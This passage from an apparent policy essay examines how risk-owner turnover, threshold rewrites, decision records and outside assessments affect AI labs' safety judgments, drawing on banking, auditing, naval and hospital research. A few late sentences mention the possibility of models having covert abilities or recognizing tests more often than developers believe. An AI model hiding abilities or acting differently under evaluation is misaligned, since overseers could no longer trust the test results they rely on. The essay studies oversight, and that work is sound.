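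The same rewrite changed the AI research threshold. Anthropic dropped the test of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, two weeks after struggling to rule this out for one of its models. The new threshold, previously the test for the higher of two levels, applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The policy therefore no longer included a question that Anthropic was finding hard to answer, although the model had not changed. Anthropic had been planning a comprehensive rewrite for other reasons, so the timing does not prove that it was avoiding the question.

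Even the new definition needed clarifying within six weeks. Readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier than doubling the overall improvement in AI. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the latter. Its staff could presumably have answered the question in April because they still remembered drafting the sentence, but a new officer several years later might have had to guess.

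Version 3.3, from May 2026, again reworded Anthropic's threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 version concerned help for state weapons programs. Version 3.0 referred instead to threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic said the newest wording would "better track the threat model of concern", which could justify either a stricter or a looser threshold. Readers can compare the wordings in Anthropic's marked-up copy, but this can't show whether any particular model would now get a different rating.

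### Four explanations

If new decision-makers caused a threshold change, it should begin around a handover, and the old and new leaders should disagree when they review the same evidence. If new evidence caused it, the old leaders would have changed their minds too. Commercial pressure should mostly produce changes that make releases easier, especially just before a launch. Outside rules should affect several companies around the time a law takes effect.

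| Change | New decision-maker | New evidence | Commercial pressure | Outside rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Possible; new leaders had arrived weeks earlier | Strong; Astra far outperformed earlier models | Unlikely for the rating, plausible for the quick release | Little sign |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Possible, through the stricter August standard | Strong; worse results than its predecessor | Mostly points the other way | Little sign |
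| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 2025 | Unlikely | No clear sign | Plausible | Little sign |
| Anthropic rewrites its policy, version 3.0 | Unlikely at the top | Partial; the old threshold had become hard to judge | Strong, through competition | Partial |
| Anthropic revises its weapons threshold, version 3.3 | Unlikely | Plausible, from its stated reason | Unclear | Little sign |

In the Astra case, the best evidence that turnover doesn't explain everything is that Pachocki, who did not take over a new post in July, changed his mind because of what happened. He acknowledged that the company had underestimated its models. Sam Altman also remained chief executive.

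Commercial pressure is harder to dismiss than the table suggests, because a cautious decision can also serve a company's interests. OpenAI was clearly willing to lose money, since it gave up an October launch and monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. But another break-in would have hurt its business, and it was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it dropped that model's successor. A label such as Critical also shows customers how powerful a product is.

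Anthropic could also have dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 either because it wanted to release models faster or because it sincerely believed that a pause on its own would make the world less safe. The public documents don't show which. They also don't rule out a new influence from lower in the company, since Holden Karnofsky, who is not the Responsible Scaling Officer, led the work on this version.

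Outside rules seem to have affected reporting more than thresholds. GovAI noted that Anthropic's new Risk Reports contain roughly the information that California and the European Union expect from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both put legal requirements that differ from their own policies in separate documents. Jackson said the GPT-6.1 decision seemed unilateral.

Anthropic's revisions also show why a policy change soon after a handover is weak evidence that the new officer caused it. The company revised its policy six times between October 15, 2024, and May 26, 2026. If a new officer had started on a random day in that period, the chance of a revision within the next three months would have been about 54 percent, even if the officer had no influence on it.

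### Scoring old cases again

The most direct test would be to have current and former risk owners judge old cases without knowing what the company decided. A lab could give them all the same test results for past models, with the names, dates and verdicts removed. OpenAI, for example, could ask Dylan Scandinaro, its former head of preparedness.

Each person would judge some files under the old definitions and others under the new ones. If current and former leaders disagreed under the same definitions, the change in leadership would explain at least part of the change in decisions. If they agreed with one another but all gave different ratings under the new definitions than under the old, the policy change would explain it. If everyone rated Astra Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol only High, that would support OpenAI's claim that the evidence had changed. Each person should also see a few files twice,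 so that the lab does not mistake inconsistency in one person's ratings for a difference between people.

The lab could test for commercial pressure in the same exercise. A random half of the judges would receive a file that mentioned a launch planned for the following week, and the rest would receive the same file without that mention. A difference between the two groups would show that the deadline affected how they read the evidence. The exercise would probably understate the real effect, since no revenue would be at stake. Dated drafts of real assessments could show whether a rating softened as a launch approached.

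A small exercise could easily miss a real difference. Adams and Baker, the two imaginary heads of safety with different criteria, would disagree on about one model in eight if one in ten were dangerous. They would have a 26 percent chance of agreeing on all the files if there were ten, and less than a 1 percent chance if there were forty. A lab may not have forty suitable cases, but it could focus on borderline ones, where people with different criteria disagree most.

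Hindsight is harder to deal with. Staff would recognize a famous model from its scores, and everyone now knows about Hugging Face. New tests also make old files hard to compare with recent ones. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it replaced two of its three tests for the most dangerous biological abilities with three new ones, but it also ran the retired tests one last time. A later team can therefore see how the same model did on both sets, and is less likely to mistake a change of test for a change in the model.

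## When does changing the risk owner improve judgment?

A lab that rescored its old cases might find that the newer risk owner had judged them better. Long service builds knowledge, but it can also make people less willing to look for or report bad news.

### What long tenure can do to judgment

Someone who has accepted a risk has a stake in being right about it. Suppose a head of safety let outside researchers use a model last spring, and a new test suggests that this was a mistake. The head of safety has to admit the mistake to report the result, while a successor can report it without embarrassment and may get credit for finding it.

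Long tenure also brings people close to those they oversee. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, describes how auditors who spend many years with one company may trust its managers too readily and repeat the same checks. The managers can then predict where the auditors will look and hide problems elsewhere. Developers at an AI lab could similarly learn which tests a long-serving head of safety cares about most and concentrate on passing those.

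Slow drift is especially hard for a veteran to see. If a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 97 percent to 95 and then to 93 over three releases, the person who approved each release sees two small drops, while a newcomer who compares the latest figure with the original standard sees one larger drop. A fresh view also helped Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisors, who soon found weaknesses in an area that the old team had rated highly.

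### Loan officers who expected a successor

The best evidence that rotation can make people more honest comes from a multinational bank in Argentina. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers who dealt with about 1,250 small and medium-sized companies. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated its likelihood of default every month, so the officers were reporting on the results of their own decisions.

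The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. It didn't always follow this rule, but once an officer had been with a client for 34 months, there was a 58 percent chance that the relationship would end within the next three months. Officers could anticipate the three-year limit, and its timing depended only on when they had taken over the client, not on the client's financial health.

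The economists compared each officer's ratings with those that other banks gave the same company in the same month, to separate the officer's honesty from the company's financial condition. They also checked how well the officer's ratings predicted default within a year. At the end of an officer's first year with a client, companies rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1, the safest grade. By the end of the second year, the difference had disappeared because officers were giving good ratings to companies that were likely to default. At the end of the third year, shortly before rotation, the difference was 28 percentage points.

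Officers who ended up keeping their clients also became more honest, so expecting a successor was enough to cause the change. Growing experience can't explain why the ratings got worse and then better, since it would have improved them steadily. Ratings that a computer produced from the companies' financial data alone showed no similar pattern.

A simplified version of the economists' model shows the incentive. Suppose half of the officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loan stays healthy 70 percent of the time, and an unskilled officer's 30 percent. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 65 percent of the time and an unskilled one 35 percent. Reporting a bad loan reveals a poor lending decision but also some alertness, and the bank should put the chance that the officer is skilled at about 44 percent. The officer keeps quiet because silence leaves that estimate at 50 percent.

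The calculation changes if a successor takes over and has an even chance of finding the problem. If the successor finds it, the first officer appears to have both lent badly and missed the warning signs, and the bank's estimate falls to about 19 percent. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 59 percent. Hiding the problem therefore gives an average estimate of 39 percent, which is worse than the 44 percent from reporting it.

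Officers' careers fitted this account. Those who downgraded a company in their third year with it later managed about 15 percent fewer companies. When a successor made the downgrade instead, the damage to the first officer was several times larger. New officers suffered no harm from reporting bad news in their first six months. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were more settled, did not change their ratings as rotation approached. The prospect of rotation may likewise have little effect on a co-founder who serves as risk owner.

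Ratings from outgoing and incoming officers were equally informative around the handover, so the study doesn't show that newcomers were better judges. The improvement came from experienced officers revealing what they already knew, so a bank that moved its officers every few months might have gained less. Hertzberg and colleagues could not estimate the best interval between moves because they observed only one rotation rule. They expected the bank to lose some of its knowledge about borrowers if assignments were shorter.

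Rotation can also weaken responsibility. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that rotation disciplines loan officers only if managers can verify what each one did. If a loan spans a handover and the evidence is mostly impressions, managers can't tell which officer to blame, and both officers have less reason to work hard. At an AI lab, a successor could rerun a saved hacking test and show that the original score was wrong, but it would be much harder to show that a predecessor had been too trusting in a conversation with the developers.

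### Do new audit partners take a fresh look?

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads a company's audit. American rules have long required partners to rotate, partly in the hope that a new one will take a "fresh look" and notice what the last one missed. After the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, the limit on how long a partner could lead the same company's audit fell from seven years to five.

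Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, tested whether rotating audit partners improves audits, using confidential data from the American audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. Their sample included about 3,300 companies and 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse during a partner's term and little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look made them better.

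An earlier version of the paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), measured audit quality by signs of manipulated accounts, faults that inspectors found in audits, and restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Only restatements varied with the partner's tenure. Companies announced more of them in the two years after a rotation, which could mean that some new partners were discovering old errors.

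Changing partners was expensive for the audit firms. Hours rose and fees fell after a rotation, and both trends reversed as the new partner settled in. New partners needed time to learn about the client, and clients could use the change to bargain. For large, complicated clients, the firms seem to have done much of this learning in advance. Partners' hours on these clients were higher in the outgoing partner's last year, which fits reports that the incoming partner "shadows" the outgoing one. After the rotation, partners' hours rose for smaller clients but not for these.

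These results give the fresh-look argument little support at five-year intervals, but they don't refute it. No partner in the sample could legally lead an audit for ten or fifteen years, when closeness to the client might matter more. Partners could also become less critical and more knowledgeable at the same rate, which would keep the average flat. Shadowing may also make the new partner's look less fresh, since someone who learns the audit from the outgoing partner may pick up that partner's assumptions.

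Larger changes had clearer effects. When several members of an audit team started on a client together, the transition was more disruptive and more likely to affect audit quality. In the 2017 version, a restatement announcement was more likely in a new team's first year, which suggests that the new team took a fresh look at the accounts. But after a change of audit firm, inspectors were more likely to find faults in the first year's audit, probably because the new auditors did not yet know the company.

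Federsel found a similar pattern for audit firms and partners in 6,103 annual audit reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. These reports list "key audit matters", the issues that the auditor judged most significant. The list changed considerably when a company changed its audit firm but only slightly when the partner changed. These changes didn't necessarily improve the list, though, and Federsel notes that Horton and colleagues found the reverse for audit quality in Italy, which improved only when the partner changed.

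A head of safety who is promoted from within and keeps the same testers and tests is like a new partner at the same audit firm. If the auditing evidence applies here, the lab should expect a fairly smooth transition and few new discoveries.

Audit firms apparently removed some partners for poor work before their five years were up. In the year before an unscheduled change, the client was more likely to publish accounts that it later had to correct. When the change had no ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, inspectors had also found more faults. Replacing a weak risk owner is the most obvious way for turnover to improve judgment, but these removals don't show that an organization should replace good ones on a schedule.

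### Why newcomers can raise what an organization knows

Another argument for turnover applies even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 statements, each either true or false. A person can be right or wrong about a statement, or have no opinion. The organization also has an official set of beliefs, called the "code", which starts out empty.

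Nobody observes the facts directly. In each round, wherever someone's belief differs from the official one in the code, there is a fixed chance that they will adopt the official belief. The code also changes, and tends to move toward the majority view among people who are right about more facts than the code is.

Over time, everyone comes to agree with the code. It can then no longer improve, even if some of its beliefs are wrong, because no disagreements remain to correct it. This happens too early if people learn the official beliefs quickly. With a 90 percent chance of adopting an official belief each round, only 1 percent of disagreements last two rounds. With a 10 percent chance, about 35 percent last ten rounds, which leaves much more time for the correct ones to be added to the code.

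March then let people leave at random and replaced them with recruits who held random beliefs. The recruits knew less than the people they replaced, so the average member's knowledge fell. But if members absorbed official beliefs quickly, a moderate amount of turnover made the code more accurate, because a few recruits were right where everyone else was wrong. If members learned slowly, the organization already had enough disagreement, and turnover only made the code less accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that low turnover helped offset the harm from absorbing official beliefs too quickly.

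A complete newcomer rarely improves a good code. On average, a recruit starts out right about only 10 of the 30 facts, and the beliefs of people less accurate than the code don't change it. The most useful person is therefore someone who has learned most of what the organization gets right but hasn't yet given up a correct belief of their own. At an AI lab, this might be a first-year tester who knows the procedures but still thinks one of the standard tests is too easy.

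In March's simulation, turnover helped most when the facts changed. Each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, but once everyone agreed, nobody updated it, and eventually it was no more accurate than chance. When 10 percent of members left each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. This result is relevant to AI labs, where a test that was hard for last year's models may reveal little about this year's.

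But the model assumes that the organization can recognize which members are more accurate than its official beliefs. A safety team seldom gets feedback clear enough for that, since most approvals lead to no disaster, whether or not they were wise. If colleagues can't tell a correct objection from a mistaken one, newcomers add disagreement but not much knowledge.

The model also replaces ordinary members of a group of 50, while a risk owner may be one person with the power to rewrite the policy. If a new head of safety holds a mistaken belief, they can make it official at once without persuading anybody. March points out that turnover would be much less useful if the new hires already agreed with the code, and a lab that recruits mainly from companies with similar tests may have this problem. A round of the simulation has no fixed length in months, so its 10 percent turnover can't serve as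 a recommended annual rate.

### What keeps an aircraft carrier working

American aircraft carriers have constant crew turnover, but they also have long-serving chief petty officers who preserve the old ways. Rochlin and colleagues thought this combination helped explain the carriers' reliability. In their account, a stable, routine workplace can become complacent, but on a carrier young officers keep arriving with new ideas and the chiefs argue for tradition and experience, so the crew keeps re-examining even its standard procedures.

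The Navy adopted rotation largely because long periods at sea are hard on people, not to make its ships safer. The researchers attribute much of rotation's benefit to the work the Navy does to cope with it. But they also note that ships often lose an individual's improvements before others have learned them, and that an officer with a talent for one task may never do it at sea again.

Training is the most important part of that work. A typical lieutenant commander is learning the current job, teaching junior officers and preparing for the next post, all at once. A carrier's crew also gets plenty of practice, landing aircraft eight to ten thousand times in a deployment of six to eight months.

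Overlapping roles provide another safeguard. Before each landing, separate teams set the four engines that control the cables that stop the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Most officers also know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.

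A small risk function has weaker versions of these protections.

| What carries knowledge on a carrier | What a small risk function is likely to have |
|---|---|
| Chief petty officers with long careers in one specialty | A few veteran testers or analysts, who may leave for a competitor |
| Thousands of repetitions in each deployment | A handful of major decisions a year |
| Many people who can do or check the same job | A deputy or a small panel |
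| Replacements who have served on similar ships | Recruits from rival companies with different tests and duties of confidentiality |

The veteran layer is probably the easiest of these to create, since even a team of six can have two people who stay for years. But it depends heavily on those two people. When David Robinson left OpenAI after writing the safety reports for 12 launches, the company couldn't borrow a replacement from a similar team, as a carrier can from another ship. Practice is harder to supply, because a safety team can rehearse on old cases but will never make as many real decisions in a decade as a carrier's crew makes in a week.

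The carrier evidence also has limits. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the researchers studied only flight operations, which may not represent the rest of a carrier's work. It also retells a story about a gun drill in which one man's role puzzled everyone until a First World War veteran recognized that he was holding the horses. Constant training can preserve useless steps as well as vital ones if nobody passes on the reasons for them.

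### When rotation is likely to help

An expected handover date gives the risk owner time to correct the record. Argentina's loan officers revealed bad news while they still had their clients, which someone who loses a post overnight can't do. But if the date is fixed, officers can put off honesty until it approaches. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that random rotation could maintain the pressure to be honest with fewer moves. Since officers who stayed became more honest too, a lab might get some of the same benefit by having an outsider recheck a few randomly chosen decisions by the head of safety each year.

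The successor must also be able to check past work and have a reason to report what they find. They need the original evidence, enough skill to reassess it and some independence from the people who made the decision. A deputy who helped write the old approvals has the skill but may be embarrassed to report mistakes in them, while an outsider is freer to criticize but may not know which approval to examine first.

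Experienced staff below the leader can help with that and keep the work going while the successor learns. But the audit results suggest a trade-off, because the same staff can carry old assumptions into the new leader's term. Changing the leader and the team at different times would preserve some memory and still bring in new opinions at both levels.

The recent changes at OpenAI met few of these conditions. Its three heads of preparedness served for about seven months on average, apparently without fixed terms. At the Argentine bank, ratings were still informative after a year and lost their value only in the second. If risk owners behave similarly, OpenAI changed heads before long tenure could do much harm. During the long vacancy, there was no successor to check the previous head's work.

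## What can written records preserve, and what do they miss?

A new risk owner can recheck a predecessor's decisions only if the organization still has the evidence and reasons behind them. Good records should help make up for turnover, but turnover can also damage them because the people who write and read them keep changing.

### How turnover and poor records feed each other

People who expect to leave soon may write less, because a careful note mostly helps their successor and takes time from work that their current boss will notice. People who plan to stay may also write little, because being the only one who understands something makes them harder to replace. Both ideas are plausible but have little direct evidence. The nearest evidence is against the first, since the loan officers in Argentina gave more honest ratings as a handover approached. However, their bank required a rating every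 month, and a successor could check it. A head of safety without such a duty might behave differently.

Case evidence better supports the next link, that successors often inherit a conclusion without its reasons. The invented lab's note "March run invalid" is an example. Further handovers make this worse. If each outgoing head passes on 80 percent of the unwritten reasons, about half remain after three handovers (0.8³ is 51 percent). The recorded conclusion stays the same, so it can come to look more certain than it did to the people who reached it.

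Even a complete record is useful only if someone reads it. In three well-documented failures, people did not keep records, did not read them or did not make them specific enough.

### Fogbank, a neglected database and one line in a log

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several American nuclear warheads. The weapons program stopped making it around the end of the 1980s, then needed it again in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) found in *Nuclear Weapons* that the program had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the program spent almost $70 million on the production problems.

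Better notes would have helped, but they would probably not have mentioned an impurity that the original workers never knew they needed. According to a 2009 article in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, a Los Alamos magazine, the new plant re-created the old process and still got poor results. Engineers eventually found that modern equipment was cleaning one of the ingredients too well, removing the impurity that the finished material depended on.

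This falls outside Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge because nobody had the knowledge to begin with, so no exit interview could have recovered it. An organization can only keep the raw material of its past work, including details that seem irrelevant, so that someone can investigate later. For an AI lab, that would mean saving full test transcripts and exact settings as well as the scores.

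NASA required project managers to consult and add to a database of lessons from past missions. *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that they rarely did either. Managers described the system as outdated, hard to use and short of material that applied to their projects. The inspector general also blamed inconsistent policies, uneven funding across NASA's centers and weak monitoring.

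The review doesn't show that any mission suffered because a manager didn't use the database. Managers had other ways to learn, including asking colleagues, which office workers in Olivera's survey also preferred. But asking colleagues works only while they are still there, so an organization with high turnover has a greater need for written records, which its managers are less used to consulting. People also search a database only if they already suspect that it holds something useful. A lesson is more likely to reach a successor if it is a step in the next release checklist, with the reason beside it.

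At Texas City, the incoming operator did read the log. The night before the explosion, workers had begun to fill the tower and some of the equipment around it with raffinate, a flammable liquid. The lead operator who did much of this work left before the end of the shift. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation, the log entry for the unit was a single line: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". The entry didn't include the liquid level or which equipment was already full. The night crew also hadn't marked off the completed steps in the startup procedure.

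The log entry probably made sense to its writer, who knew what "some" meant. If the log had included required boxes for the tower's level and each valve's position, the writer would have had less need to guess what the reader didn't know. Even so, a fuller entry might not have prevented the explosion, since faulty instruments later misled the day crew and the site had much wider problems.

### Do closely followed procedures protect against turnover?

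The best evidence that written procedures can limit the harm from turnover comes from retail stores. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of data from the American stores of a large chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but higher turnover had no negative effect on performance where managers enforced them.

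The chain prescribed standards for all its stores, so the difference lay in how closely people followed them. That fits NASA's experience with its database. However, a manager who enforces procedures may also hire and train people more carefully, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

The result is unlikely to carry over to rare, novel risk decisions. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. A store employee shelves products every day, the right method is known, and mistakes soon show up. A risk owner decides rarely, often about systems that nobody has seen before, and may never learn which decisions were wrong.

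Parts of a risk owner's job are routine, like shelving in a shop. Someone has to run the same tests in the same way, file the results and check whether old exceptions have expired. Strict procedures should protect this work from turnover for much the same reasons as in a shop. For work that requires judgment, the research on bank examiners is a better guide, and it supported moderate limits on discretion over a simple formula. Procedures can also become outdated. A new head of safety may run every test required by a procedure written for last year's models and still miss a new danger.

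### A usable decision record

A record for a go/no-go decision should therefore leave room for judgment and show how it was used. It should include the question, the threshold applied, the evidence seen, the reasons, any dissent, any exceptions with their expiry dates, and what would change the decision. The example below is for a later release at the invented lab, which requires stronger safeguards for a model that can complete a hazardous laboratory procedure in at least half of its attempts.

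| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May the lab sell access to Model B from October 12 with its present safeguards? |
| Threshold applied | A success rate of 50 percent. Testers give the model a search engine and count an attempt with a missing step as a failure. To pass, the model must score so low that a model with a true rate of 50 percent would do as badly less than 5 percent of the time. |
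| Evidence seen | 84 successes in 200 attempts (42 percent). A model at exactly 50 percent would do this badly about 1.4 percent of the time. The head of safety excluded an earlier run of 31 successes in 40 because the instructions gave away part of the answer. Two engineers confirmed this; transcripts attached. |
| Decision and reasons | Release. In 22 of the failed attempts, the model omitted only one step, always the same one. Two outside specialists judged that a novice could not supply it. |
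| Dissent | One tester would count those 22 attempts as successes, for a total of 106 out of 200 (53 percent). |
| Exceptions | Fifty outside researchers may use the model without the new monitoring system until January 31. Their access then ends automatically unless the head of safety renews it in writing. |
| What would change the decision | 88 or more successes in a repeat of the test, or evidence that a novice can get past the missing step. |

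The head of safety would sign and date it.

Without this record, the file might contain only "Model B: below threshold", and a successor would not know how close the decision was. If four of the 22 disputed attempts had counted as successes, the total would have reached 88, and the model would have failed the lab's 5 percent test. With the record, the successor would also know which decision to reopen if a company starts selling a kit next spring that performs the missing step.

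The last field partly protects against normalization of deviance. It gives later readers a standard that predates the most recently accepted result, though they can still waive it.

Recorded dissent could also preserve some of the knowledge that managers avoid writing down, such as whose warnings tend to be right. After several years, a successor could compare past objections with what happened, even if no one had ranked the testers. But people may object less if their names stay on file, especially if a court could later order the lab to hand over the file. The lab could let them object anonymously, but then a successor couldn't tell whose warnings had been right.

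Even an honest record contains only the reasons that someone noticed and was willing to sign. The entry that closed Challenger's O-ring problem did not include the reason an engineer had requested the closure. If the form is very long, busy successors may not read it. One page with the transcripts attached is probably a reasonable compromise, though the case for it is based on failures like the three above rather than on a trial.

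### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise to write down

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies require many of the same entries but organize them differently. OpenAI documents a decision about a particular model or product. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all relevant models as of a given date, which makes the overall risk easier to see but the history of one decision harder to find.

| Part of the record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
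|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A Capabilities Report with test results and anything that affects how to interpret them | Tests and other evidence for each model covered |
| Threshold | The Safety Advisory Group's ruling on whether the model has reached it | Whether models have crossed the relevant thresholds |
| Reasons | The group's decision and reasoning | The risk analysis and whether the benefits justify the risk |
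| Dissent | Not mentioned in the promise to document decisions | Internal criticism goes to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust |
| Exceptions | Not mentioned in the same promise | The next report covers noteworthy departures from earlier practice, including temporary ones |
| What would reopen the question | A change in how people can use a model, if the existing reports no longer apply | A significantly more capable model, among other triggers |

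When a model needs safeguards, OpenAI also requires a Safeguards Report. It matches each way the model could cause severe harm with the protections against it, and estimates how well those protections work and how much risk remains. It must also list any notable limitations in the information. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across releases, so a new risk owner will often rely on an analysis that someone else wrote for an earlier model.

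OpenAI's promise to keep internal records doesn't mention the chief executive's reasons. OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. If the chief executive overruled the group, a successor would need both the group's reasons and the chief executive's to understand the disagreement.

Anthropic has a more explicit duty to review past decisions. In each Risk Report, it must cover the decisions it has made since the previous report to use certain new models internally, explaining how it made them and whether they still seem reasonable given new information. This resembles rescoring old cases, except that the company reviews its own decisions and already knows the outcome.

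Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows one way to preserve an argument. Its section on misaligned models divides the case for low risk into numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. A list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A new officer who learned that this was happening could look for the claims it affects instead of rebuilding the whole argument.

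Anthropic's change log gives reasons for many revisions to its policy, but some entries explain much more than others. The July 2026 entry on automated AI research covers a hard case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold and explained why, so a future officer facing that case would not have to guess. The May 2026 entry on the weapons threshold gives only a brief, general reason, although the August Risk Report has a section on the change.

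Records of past shortcomings are useful too. In 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had failed to follow its first policy exactly. For example, it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but anyone comparing those scores with later ones now knows that the older scores may be too low.

The company also keeps its old safety goals on record after it has met or significantly changed them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to build an internal method that would match or beat outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards. The entry includes the target date (January 1, 2027), Anthropic's "moderate confidence" of success and the completion date (October 6, 2026). Because the original wording is on file, a later manager can't quietly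 rewrite a missed goal to look like a success.

Who may read the full record also matters. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that as the company grew, some important information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred readers are still a strong defense against forgetting, since about 25 would remain after three years even if half left each year. However, employees who only read a report would not have heard the debate over it.

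### What the public and outside assessors can see

The public gets a reduced version of these records. OpenAI may redact or summarize what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property. For example, in its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that neither of two models reached High in AI self-improvement and that it had therefore applied its existing safeguards. That statement records the finding and the resulting decision about safeguards, but not whether anyone on the advisory group disagreed.

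Anthropic must disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports and tries to give a brief reason. It must also get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's AI research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and comment on the redactions. In other cases, Anthropic's trust can request a review.

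Outside assessors gained more access to the labs during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran an early pilot of company-wide risk assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model and its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication.

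By October, assessors were reading one of the decision documents, Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR then got much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on hidden information, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

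This access led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A future Responsible Scaling Officer can now read the original assessment alongside a published objection from people who had seen the private evidence.

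OpenAI began a similar program in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff would assess OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, with access to some internal tests and to the written arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI can request redactions, but its board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, giving it an outside account that doesn't depend on whoever is running safety at the time.

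Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Conversations and messages matter for institutional memory because they may contain doubts that never reached a formal report.

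Assessors also can't freely publish what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo publicly use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a departing engineer is the only person who remembers why the lab discounted a test, Apollo may have no second source. It can still publish that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

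## Which handovers and rules of tenure keep judgment steady?

A handover transfers information, open issues and authority from one post-holder to the next. Even a complete file will leave a successor with questions, and the person who can answer them may be available for only a few more weeks. Hospitals have the best measurements of whether a good handover prevents mistakes, because doctors hand over patients every day. The evidence is weaker for rules of tenure, such as fixed terms and limits on temporary cover, although some have been in force for decades.

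### Five steps for handing over a patient

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a program called I-PASS on children's wards at nine American and Canadian hospitals. I-PASS is an acronym for the five steps that residents (doctors in specialist training) followed when they handed a patient to a colleague. The last column of the table is an untested adaptation of these steps for when the invented lab's head of safety is leaving.

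| Step | On the ward | At the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which decisions were closest, such as Model B, which passed by four attempts |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in and what has happened since | How the lab reached its last few decisions |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Decide by January 31 whether the fifty outside researchers keep their access |
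| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do then | Reopen the Model B decision if a company starts selling a kit for the missing step |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The successor explains each decision back to the person who made it |

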